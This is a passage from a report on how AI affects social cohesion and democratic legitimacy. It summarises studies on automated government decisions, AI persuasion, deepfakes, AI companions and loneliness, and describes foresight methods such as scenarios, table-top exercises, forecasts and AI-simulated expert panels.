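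Australia may already have another example. In November 2026, *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a news report from the Vietnamese outlet Tin Tức, described a warning by the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, about a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the human assessors are not allowed to correct its results. Although a person formally takes part, this is very different from the arrangement that Germans accepted in the experiments, in which officials could reject what AI proposed. A bill before the Australian parliament would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and offer a review.

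More capable AI could also make errors harder to prove. Someone could disprove a Robodebt notice with a payslip, but no single document can disprove a subtle judgement about how much care a person needs. Citizens may not know that AI was involved. Marsh (2026) asks in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* what it means for democracy if officials let chatbots shape their decisions. If an official follows a chatbot's advice and signs the letter, the decision is formally a human one, so a right to appeal against automated decisions might not cover it.

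### Losers' consent and AI-mediated deliberation

AI might also strengthen legitimacy by helping people understand one another before a decision. Democracies depend on "losers' consent", the willingness of people who don't get the outcome they wanted to accept it as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (April 2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested a system meant to encourage this. An AI interviewer talked with people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. The system then placed them on a chart according to their predicted support for a proposal, and other participants could listen to recordings of their experiences.

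The researchers randomly assigned 181 American online workers to have the interview, see the chart, do both or neither. Each participant then voted on three proposals, including a $30-an-hour minimum wage, and the researchers scripted the results so that everyone lost every vote.

Among people who had not had the interview, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Participants who saw it also tended to regard others as more rational and more worthy of respect. Their support for the proposals did not detectably change. This is encouraging because losers' consent means accepting a decision without being persuaded by it. The effect on willingness to comply was smaller (0.34) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The chart did not make people noticeably more willing to engage with those who disagreed.

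People who had been interviewed felt more heard, but the chart raised their trust by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so reacted more negatively to losing. If so, the system might work less well in real politics, where people care about the result and have to live with it. One participant said in a follow-up interview that winning would mean the organisers had listened, but that they wouldn't feel heard if they lost.

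The comparison also favored the chart, because people who didn't see it got little more than the result and a statement that the majority had decided. A leaflet with the arguments on each side might also have increased trust, and no group used a similar process run by people. The experiment therefore shows that information about other participants can increase trust, but not that the information has to come from AI.

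A larger project, published in *Science* in October 2024 by Tessler, Bakker (who also worked on the losers' consent study) and colleagues, tested a Google DeepMind system called the "Habermas Machine" as a mediator. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who connected legitimacy with free and reasoned discussion. Members of a small group each write their opinion privately. One model drafts several statements the group might support, and another predicts how each member would rank them. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

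In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also moved closer together. The researchers found that successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's position. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professional facilitators. The groups also made no binding decisions, so the study is better evidence that AI can find wording people like than that it can get them to accept a political defeat.

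Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Jungherr (2025), one of the researchers behind the British experiment on control, points out that deliberation is voluntary and that having to deal with AI may put people off. A survey experiment found considerable public scepticism about deliberation with AI, and people's willingness to take part depended on their attitudes to AI. An assembly that mostly attracted people who like AI could reach agreement more easily but represent the public less well.

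### Acceptance without justification

All of these experiments measure whether people accept a decision, not whether it deserves acceptance. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, a July 2026 paper on AI and law, argues that public decisions must be accurate but also need a legal basis, reasons, transparency, participation and a way to have them reviewed. Robodebt, for example, had no legal basis, and that would have been true even if everyone who received a notice had believed it.

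Many people paid, some probably because they assumed that the government's figures were right. Others may have been too frightened or tired to argue. An official who counted payments or complaints could have mistaken their compliance for acceptance.

The losers' consent experiment shows how a government might get people to genuinely accept an unfair process. Fulay and colleagues chose which participants' profiles appeared on the chart so that the crowd matched the scripted result, and a supporter of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. Trust rose even though this selection of authentic voices created a false majority. This was a reasonable way to study people who lose a vote, but a government could use the same method to make a decision it had already made look like the public's choice.

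Starke and Lünich warn that voters might reject AI even if it produces good policies through a fair and transparent process. Someone who objects to AI setting the budget may want elected politicians to decide however good the AI's budget would be, so the objection isn't necessarily a mistake about the AI's quality.

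## Evidence on AI in public information and personal relationships

Most people use AI more in private life than when dealing with the state. They ask it about politics, watch videos made with it and sometimes treat it as a friend. AI could therefore affect social cohesion by changing what citizens believe about public life or how much they rely on one another.

Claims about AI and public information often conflate changed opinions, false beliefs and general distrust. Accurate information can change someone's opinion of a tax without giving them a false belief. A person who distrusts everything may hold few false beliefs but still dismiss a true report of corruption.

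### How much AI changes opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no conversation. Reading a short message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinions by about 6 points. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

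In these experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points to its persuasive effect, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a system to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and it made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not prevent most people from obtaining persuasive AI.

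Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change people's views of candidates rather than issues. About two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles produced shifts of about ten points.

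In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that about a third of the effect lasted a month. They put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. But shifts on a preference scale can't be compared directly with shifts in the vote, because a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 in favour of Harris will still vote for Trump. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and voters outside a study can end the conversation.

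Newer models persuade better than experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours and could earn bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, while AI moved them by 12.9. The advantage seems to come from volume, because AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching.

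The same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A single conversation therefore has little effect months later, although 1.9 points could still matter in a close vote. No comparable study has tested the effect of discussing politics with the same assistant every week.

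AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British participants. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Battiston and colleagues' invented speeches had much less effect on whether people said they would sign, perhaps because a speech can't answer a reader's doubts or ask for a signature. The AI conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

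None of this necessarily harms cohesion, because democratic politics consists largely of people trying to persuade and mobilise one another. The danger is greater if one side has much better AI than the other, or if the companies that supply both sides choose which positions their AI will argue for. Persuaders must also get people to listen, which researchers did by paying these participants. Conversations in the contest with debaters typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters will spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot.

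### False beliefs

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI models' factual claims were accurate, but the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that about 30% of claims would be inaccurate under the most persuasive combination of methods.

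The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. Explicitly instructing one model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive. A campaign could in principle use AI that is both persuasive and honest, but the campaign would have to check the AI's honesty, because listeners are poor at judging it. In the contest with debaters, whether listeners thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

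These experiments measured opinions about policies and checked the accuracy of the claims separately, so they don't show how many participants came to believe a particular falsehood. Someone might accept the overall argument without remembering any of its statistics.

AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had AI argue against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But experiments have shown that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, so its effect on public knowledge depends heavily on the aims of the people who deploy it.

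### Doubting what is real

If people know that AI can fake a recording, a politician caught on tape can say the tape is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend". It harms public debate even if nobody believes a single fake, because voters lose a way of holding politicians to account.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) is the best direct test of whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of a real scandal, and some then read that the politician had called the story misinformation. The denials raised support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but had no clear effect when they had watched it on video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI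 video became common, so denying video evidence may work better now.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss genuine recordings as fake, as a problem of probability. If 100 of every 1,000 political recordings are fake, and a detector catches 80% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones, then 20 fakes and 855 genuine recordings pass. A recording that passes has only about a 2% chance of being fake, so a claim that it is fake should convince almost nobody.

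One proposed remedy is for cameras and news organisations to attach a digital signature that proves where a recording came from. If 90% of genuine recordings had one, a politician could hardly deny those. But the unsigned recordings that passed the detector would then include only about 86 genuine ones alongside the same 20 fakes, so an unsigned recording would have a 19% chance of being fake. This would make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings that lack a signature, such as one a bystander might make on an old phone.

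*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined the 106 most-liked replies to a March 2024 post containing a faked recording of General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, ordering abuses against civilians. Most people who distrusted the post did so because it clashed with their politics, and 37% of the replies attacked the source. These people were right to distrust the fake, but the same reasoning could lead them to reject a genuine recording. Others believed the recording but rejected the story told around it. However, popular replies to one post are not a representative sample of Sudanese opinion, and people who reply tend to have stronger views than those who don't.

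AI also affects what people see by ranking posts. Digital Watch's *Algorithm design and platform models fuel fractured realities* summarises a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that links algorithmic feeds to polarisation and falling trust in government. It may be hard to fix this problem by changing what feeds contain. In a field experiment on Twitter, people whose feeds leaned towards the other side became more active but did not report understanding that side any better.

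Labels that disclose the use of AI might also do less than their supporters hope. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label matters more on a faked video of a politician, where viewers learn from it that the politician never said what the video shows. This could prevent a false belief even if it doesn't change anyone's vote, but frequent labels might make viewers more suspicious of genuine footage.

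### AI and hostility between parties

Conversations with AI can also reduce hostility, as can the deliberation tools that help groups draft joint statements. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo et al., 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. In one, Democrats who talked for ten minutes to a chatbot playing a typical Republican then rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth. The rating was 17 among Democrats who had instead chatted with AI about cats and dogs or played a video game.

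In another study, participants chose between a three-minute conversation with a real supporter of the other party and three minutes thinking about their own death. Of those who had first discussed immigration with a chatbot representing the other side, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group. The difference is small, but it suggests that AI can encourage human contact instead of replacing it.

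The chatbots seem to have worked mainly by correcting mistaken beliefs about the other party. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. The chatbot playing a Republican also understated this, but by less than the Democrats had. Republicans saw Democrats more accurately to begin with and gained less from talking to a chatbot. A chatbot that played a caricature could presumably make matters worse.

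In the final study, little of the added warmth remained after a week. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which tested chatbots that defied partisan stereotypes, also found that most effects had weakened by the follow-up, and suggests that a single conversation may not be enough. This fading makes chatbots less useful for reducing polarization, though it also makes AI persuasion less alarming.

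### AI companions and loneliness

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend and 68% had asked it for advice. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that, after adjustment for other factors, young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of severe loneliness. For example, if 25% of those who didn't use AI as a companion were severely lonely, about 36% of those who did would be.

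The survey can't show that AI caused the difference, because it questioned each person only once and can't establish whether the loneliness or the AI companion came first. Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company. Something else, such as bullying or a move to a new town, could cause both, and the researchers could adjust only for what they measured. The 33% also includes people who tried an AI companion once. The survey used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, as Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) points out, so the percentages may not hold for young people in general.

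Most of them still have human friends. In the median country, 93% had a close friend they saw in person, and only 4% had friends online but none in person. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be 'their real, unfiltered selves'* describes an American survey of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 by the Rithm Project, a non-profit, in which 53% used AI alongside human support rather than in its place. Respondents from low-income households were much lonelier than those from richer ones but much less likely to use AI, so AI use can't explain the gap.

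A smaller group may be at greater risk than the averages indicate. The Rithm Project found some young people who had plenty of friends but took their problems to AI because they felt they couldn't burden anyone. PhillyVoice describes a study of companion chatbot users in which heavy use was associated with poor well-being among people who had few offline relationships. This is also a correlation, but it identifies a group that researchers should follow over time.

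Randomised trials can separate cause from effect, but those run so far have been short. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

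Participants who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and spent less time with others. But they chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so this comparison, like the Gallup survey, can't show whether heavier use caused either difference. By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either change would have happened without one.

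Other experiments have found that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, including over a week, partly because users feel heard. A week may be long enough to measure comfort, but it is too short to show whether users stop calling their friends. In The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), the psychologist Adam Grant argues that people need to feel they add value to others' lives as well as receive care. A chatbot doesn't need a user's help, which is a reason to expect the comfort to fade. This is plausible, but longer trials are needed to test it.

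*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of American adults polled expected AI to weaken bonds between people. Most users of AI companions also expected more isolation and loneliness, though many reported comfort and good advice (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026). They may be drawing on their own experience or repeating a common worry about other people.

### From individuals to a society

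All of these studies measured individuals. Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed research on AI and cohesion and found mostly conceptual work. They list empirical evidence and the long-term effect on social relationships as the main gaps. The persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 came after the review's main search, but they do little to fill these gaps because they measured people's opinions about policies, not ties between citizens.

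Adding up the effects measured in individuals would not give the effect on a society, partly because experiments ensure that people are exposed to the AI. If a chatbot moves the opinions of people who talk to it by ten points, but only 2% of voters do, average opinion moves by 0.2 points. Rival chatbots could also cancel out each other's effect on average opinion, though the two camps might still move further apart if each person listened only to their own side's chatbot.

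Some effects also reach people who never use AI. If a teenager confides in a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses a confidant too. A trial that measured only the teenager would not detect the friend's loss and might record an improvement. A person can feel less lonely while having fewer ties, so AI companions could both raise well-being and lower social cohesion. Similarly, a voter who doubts every video may avoid being fooled, but if most voters do the same, a witness can no longer expose a corrupt official by filming them.

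Institutions can also amplify small effects or cancel them out. A one-point shift in vote share can decide the result in a close seat but not in a safe one. Schools that ban phones might keep some friendships from moving onto screens, and a trusted public broadcaster might be able to settle whether a recording is real.

To measure AI's effects on a whole society, researchers would need to compare places where AI arrived at different times or in different forms, and ask people about trust between groups as well as their own mood. Luna Carmeno and colleagues describe a study of 137 countries that linked wider use of AI to lower well-being, but countries that adopt AI quickly differ from others in many ways that could also affect well-being. A better study would randomly choose which schools are offered an AI companion, then follow the friendships of every pupil in all the schools, including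 pupils who never used it.

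## How scenarios, role-play exercises and expert forecasts are made

Surveys and experiments can only measure the effects of AI that already exists. To prepare for more capable systems, governments use foresight, the organised study of possible futures to improve present decisions. Scenarios are structured accounts of futures that could plausibly happen. Even a detailed scenario in which public trust collapses is not a prediction that it will. In role-play exercises, people act as decision-makers in an invented crisis. In expert forecasts, specialists estimate the probability of a particular event.

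### Building scenarios from combinations

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is a useful example because it explains each step. The office built this set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts:

1. It chose "critical uncertainties", factors that are both very important and very uncertain. An initial list of 27 became five broad ones: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics.
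2. It gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, one extreme was gradual improvement under human oversight, and the other was AI that could set its own goals and improve itself.
3. It combined the outcomes. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The office removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted to help choose a varied and interesting five.
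4. It wrote a story for each of the five, putting back the detail that the two extremes had left out.

The screening in the third step is a form of morphological analysis, which lists the possible states of each factor and rules out combinations that don't fit together. Analysts usually compare two factors at a time. Five uncertainties make 10 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so a full check takes 40 judgements.

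Access and safety are a good pair to work through by hand. In the 2023 definitions, "controlled access" means that big technology companies own most of the leading AI, and "open access" means that many start-ups and open-source groups run it on their own machines. A "more safe" future requires safety measures that work reliably and keep up with new uses of AI.

| | More safe | Less safe |
|---|---|---|
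| **Controlled access** | Plausible: a few companies apply good safeguards | Plausible: the same companies release products before testing them fully |
| **Open access** | Doubtful: every small developer would have to keep the safeguards | Plausible: some developers remove the safeguards |

New regulation might make small developers keep their safeguards, but the scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government. A panel could therefore reasonably rule out the combination of open access and high safety. The other three uncertainties have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, so this judgement would remove 8 of the 32 futures. The judgement could be wrong, since a developer might invent safeguards that nobody can remove. The remaining combinations are the ones a group of experts found believable at the time, which may not include everything that could happen.

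With so few uncertainties, checking pairs doesn't save any judgements, because it takes 40 and there are only 32 whole combinations to check. It saves many in larger designs. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the June 2026 update, has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. Each of the 15 pairs of uncertainties has 25 combinations of scores, so checking them all would take 375 judgements. At three minutes per judgement, a panel would need two hours for the first design's 40 and almost 19 hours for the 375.

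The finer scale lets a panel consider how much safety is compatible with open access, not just whether the two are compatible. But the scores are easy to misread because they are relative to what seems plausible for 2030. A score of 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026, and a score of 1 for labour displacement still includes some lost jobs.

Labour displacement is the new sixth uncertainty. In 2023 it was part of the uncertainty about how widely people use AI, although a country could use AI everywhere and lose few jobs. Social cohesion and trust have no scale of their own. The Government Office for Science covers some social effects in the stories, mainly under adoption and labour displacement, and suggests that policymakers develop others, such as loneliness and inequality. The scenario writers therefore added most of the material about trust to a combination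 themselves, and the screening of combinations did not test it.

### A design with nine yes-or-no questions

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI automates AI research and speeds it up or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI.

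The five scenarios came from a larger design, since two variables with two values each would give only four. According to the Centre for Future Generations' account of the method, its team listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. Nine questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team ruled out some pairs and triplets of answers, grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of future, and revised the drafts with comments from 20 outside experts.

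One of the triplets shows why checking pairs may not be enough. In it, one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one, and there is no international agreement to coordinate AI development. The first two conditions can't both be true if the leader is an American company. The team thought they could both be true only under such an agreement, so it struck out the 64 combinations that contained the triplet. Read literally, though, they would also both be true if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, so the rule removed that future too.

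The team excluded some futures for reasons that had little to do with plausibility. For example, it left out those in which powerful models that anyone can download are not misused, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy. The share of the ten endings that involve misuse therefore reflects the team's priorities more than the risk of misuse.

Job loss and public backlash were on the longer list but not among the final nine factors. The Centre for Future Generations reasoned that job loss depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and that backlash matters mainly through its influence on other factors, such as whether companies keep building larger models. Both can still appear in the stories, but two countries with the same AI would count as the same combination even if one accepted it and the other rioted. This makes sense for a study of how AI develops, but it seriously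 limits what the study can show about how societies react.

### Futures wheels

Researchers can also start from a single change and trace its consequences. In a futures wheel, participants write the change at the centre, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in further rings, usually up to a third.

Dujardin, Goran and colleagues used this method at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for *Futures of EU democracy* (2026). They went through more than a thousand early signs of change and grouped 62 of them into nine "emerging issues", such as AI that helps people deliberate about politics. They chose issues that ran against current trends or in a new direction, because policymakers already knew about the trends.

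More than 80 experts took part in three workshops and made three wheels in each. They voted on which outcomes were most and least desirable, then traced the steps that could lead to them. The researchers looked for outcomes that recurred across the wheels and combined those that seemed likely to occur together into four scenarios for 2050. At a final workshop, around 50 experts added detail to the scenarios, partly by discussing how five invented people would fare in each.

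One wheel began with new ways for public authorities to communicate with citizens, such as games about the national budget. On one path, officials communicate honestly and want to hear from people. Trust rises, more citizens ask for a say, policies improve, and people become more willing to accept difficult trade-offs. On the other, officials use the same tools to manipulate people. Citizens lose trust and stop taking part, and hostile outsiders find it easier to spread disinformation.

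A wheel like this is more useful for thinking about legitimacy than a score on a scale, because each step is a testable claim. For example, researchers could test experimentally whether honest explanations of a budget make people more willing to accept cuts. But the method doesn't systematically check whether consequences on different branches can occur together, and the participants decide which consequences to include.

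### Backcasting and stress tests

A government can use its scenarios to test its plans. The Government Office for Science recommends stress-testing, which means asking how a policy would perform in each scenario and how it would have to change to meet its aims.

A country might pay for unemployment benefits with a tax on wages. In the 2026 scenario "Slow Burn", AI displaces few workers, so the scheme could probably continue largely unchanged. In "Transformation Economy", AI displaces a large share of office workers and most of the profits go abroad. More people would claim benefits while revenue from the wage tax fell, and a tax on domestic profits might not fill the gap. The government can see this weakness without knowing how likely the scenario is, but it would need a probability to decide how much to spend on fixing it.

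This use explains why the UK scenarios leave out new government policy. If a scenario already included a successful response to job losses, nobody could use it to test another. But leaving out new policy makes the scenarios look worse than the future their authors expect. The office deliberately included no largely favourable scenario in 2023, and added a more hopeful one for balance in 2026.

In backcasting, a government describes the future it wants, then works back to the steps that would lead there. Suppose it wants everyone refused a benefit by AI in 2035 to be able to get a decision from a human official within two weeks. It would need enough trained officials by 2034, a legal right to such a review before that, and, soon, contracts requiring suppliers to record how their systems reach decisions. Backcasting can show that a distant goal depends on a decision due next year, but it can't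 show that the plan would work.

### "Day After" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs "Day After" exercises to find out what people recommend when they have little time to think and others are arguing with them, unlike officials who are reading a scenario. It first used the format to study the spread of nuclear weapons, and later to study attacks on computer networks, the subject of RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

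In the version about advanced AI, players take the roles of senior officials on the US National Security Council. They learn of an emergency that is also a sign of where AI is heading. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The players work out what the crisis means, consider options prepared by their staff and recommend a course of action to the president. According to Girven, a session lasts two hours, and RAND ran 52 of them in about a year, using nine crises. The players' combined time came to more than 1,400 hours, which suggests about 13 players per session.

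*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of a cabinet. In each session, 15 to 20 officials dealt with one crisis over two turns. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and the second turn added a new development.

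These exercises produce decisions and the reasons people give for them. Running the same crisis several times, as Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) did for *Infinite Potential*, can help show whether a recommendation comes from the situation or from one persuasive player.

However, the organisers write the crisis. If their script includes riots after mass layoffs, the exercise can show whether officials would send the police or offer income support, but not whether layoffs would cause riots. To learn how the public might react, organisers would at least need some players to act as citizens, and even then a few people pretending to have lost their jobs would be weak evidence of what millions would do.

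### Forecasts with probabilities

A forecast starts with a question whose answer will be clear to everyone by a set date. Forecasters give their probabilities separately, and the organisers combine them, often by taking the median. In the Delphi method, experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

It can be hard to write a forecasting question that is both informative about AI and easy to settle. The Centre for Future Generations defined "job loss" as a rise in US unemployment of at least five percentage points, compared with the baseline, because of AI. A forecasting question based on this definition would also need a deadline and an agreed way of deciding what AI had caused. If unemployment stood at 4% when they wrote the question, the organisers could instead ask whether the official rate would reach 9% in any month before 2031. Anyone could check the answer,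 but it would be less informative about AI because an ordinary deep recession could also push unemployment that high.

Once the answer is known, organisers can score a forecast, which they can't do with a scenario. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. One score means little, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so organisers average scores over many questions to see whose probabilities deserve attention.

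Neither the British Government Office for Science nor the Brussels think tank says how likely its scenarios are. Forecasters couldn't sensibly assign probabilities to the British scenarios anyway, because the office expects the real future to combine elements of several of them, and nobody could tell afterwards which one had happened.

A scenario's place in a set can also mislead readers about how likely it is. For "Take-off", its fastest scenario, the Centre for Future Generations estimated that AI would score 1.21 on a test of AI research skills by the end of 2025. That was also the median prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting website, so the fastest scenario was not an extreme case on this measure for that year.

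### Replacing the experts with AI

AI already helps to write scenarios. Dujardin and colleagues used their institution's own AI tool to help draft parts of theirs. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) propose replacing the experts with AI. They tried this on Germany's energy transition up to 2050.

One Google model played five experts, in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. Its instructions were to argue, avoid agreeing too quickly and reach one conclusion on each point. The simulated panel chose 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the strictness of climate policy, and gave each three possible states. It then scored how strongly each state of one factor encourages or discourages each state of every other factor, from −3 to +3. Influence can differ by direction, so there are 15 × 14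 = 210 ordered pairs with nine scores each, or 1,890 scores. Human experts would need more than 94 hours at three minutes per score.

The scores allow a subtler check than ruling out pairs. Suppose strict policy scores +2 for low emissions and −2 for high emissions, while poor public acceptance scores −1 for low emissions and +1 for high. Low emissions then total +1 and high emissions −1, so a future with strict policy, poor acceptance and high emissions is inconsistent. The method accepts a scenario only if every factor is in its highest-scoring state or tied for it.

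Ross and Ross ran the system forward 10,000 times with random disturbances. A second simulated panel, with ten "stakeholders" such as industry and households, chose one path, and a third panel turned that path into numbers for energy models. The discussions came to more than 250,000 words, which people can read and check in full.

Ross and Ross expect the method to cut scenario work from months to days. It could also be much cheaper, which would help countries that can't afford large expert panels. Human experts seldom have time to repeat a workshop, but with this method researchers could rerun the exercise with different participants, for instance to see how the preferred path changes when there are more trade unionists and fewer investors.

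However, because one model plays all five characters, they are not independent sources of knowledge. If the model is wrong about how people react to job losses, all five may make the same mistake, and their agreement would add little. Using a different model for each expert, which Ross and Ross suggest as an option, would help only if the models make different mistakes. The 10,000 runs calculate what follows from the scores but don't test whether the scores are right, so if trust recovers in 70% of runs, that doesn't mean it has a 70% chance of recovering in reality.

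Ross and Ross present their work as a proof of concept and do not compare the simulated panel with a human one. They warn that a path can pass the consistency check and still make an unconvincing story, so they recommend that people review the paths. The instructions also affected the result, since the second panel was instructed to prefer paths that reach net-zero emissions by 2050 unless it could justify an exception.

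A simulated panel also lacks some benefits of having real people take part. A benefits manager may know of a problem nobody has written down, and officials who argue over a scenario may remember it when they make a decision. Public consent is even harder to simulate. A model playing "civil society" can produce objections that planners have missed, but if its output accepts a compromise, that doesn't mean any citizen has agreed.

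### What each method yields

The table lists the main result of each method. Projects often combine methods, so one publication may contain more than one kind of result.

| Method | What people do | Main result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological analysis | Combine possible outcomes and remove those that don't fit together | A possibility | Government Office for Science |
| Futures wheel | Trace the consequences of one change, ring by ring | A causal story | Dujardin and colleagues |
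| "Day After" exercise | Respond to an invented crisis in assigned roles | A decision under pressure | Shamir and colleagues |
| Expert forecast | Estimate the chance of a clearly defined event | A probability | Metaculus |
| Simulated expert panel | Have AI play the experts, then check its judgements for consistency | A possibility, with reasons written by AI | Ross and Ross |

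## What published scenarios say about cohesion and legitimacy

Between July 2025 and June 2026, three public bodies and a think tank published sets of AI scenarios in which people lose trust in one another, in AI or in those who govern them. The reasons differ from set to set. Only Dujardin and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, make political legitimacy their main subject. In the other sets, legitimacy comes up mostly in passing, in stories about jobs, companies and international rivalry.

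### Job losses, public services and protest

The Government Office for Science describes how the public feels about AI in each of its five scenarios for Britain in 2030. The table lists these reactions alongside each scenario's score for labour displacement, which runs from 1 (AI mainly helps workers) to 5 (AI mainly replaces them).

| Future | Labour displacement | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|
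| Slow Burn | 1 | Considerable opposition to AI, and populist parties campaign against it |
| Open Frontier | 3 | Mixed: most people like some uses of AI and hate or fear others |
| Augmented Growth | 2 | Fairly high trust in AI, though less than in humans |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | Large protests and populist campaigns, with AI the decisive political issue |
| Take-Off | 5 | Mass protests by part of the population, and damaged social trust |

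The largest protests occur in the two futures with the most job losses. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. Opinion splits between people facing unemployment and a minority of professionals and asset owners who take most of the gains.

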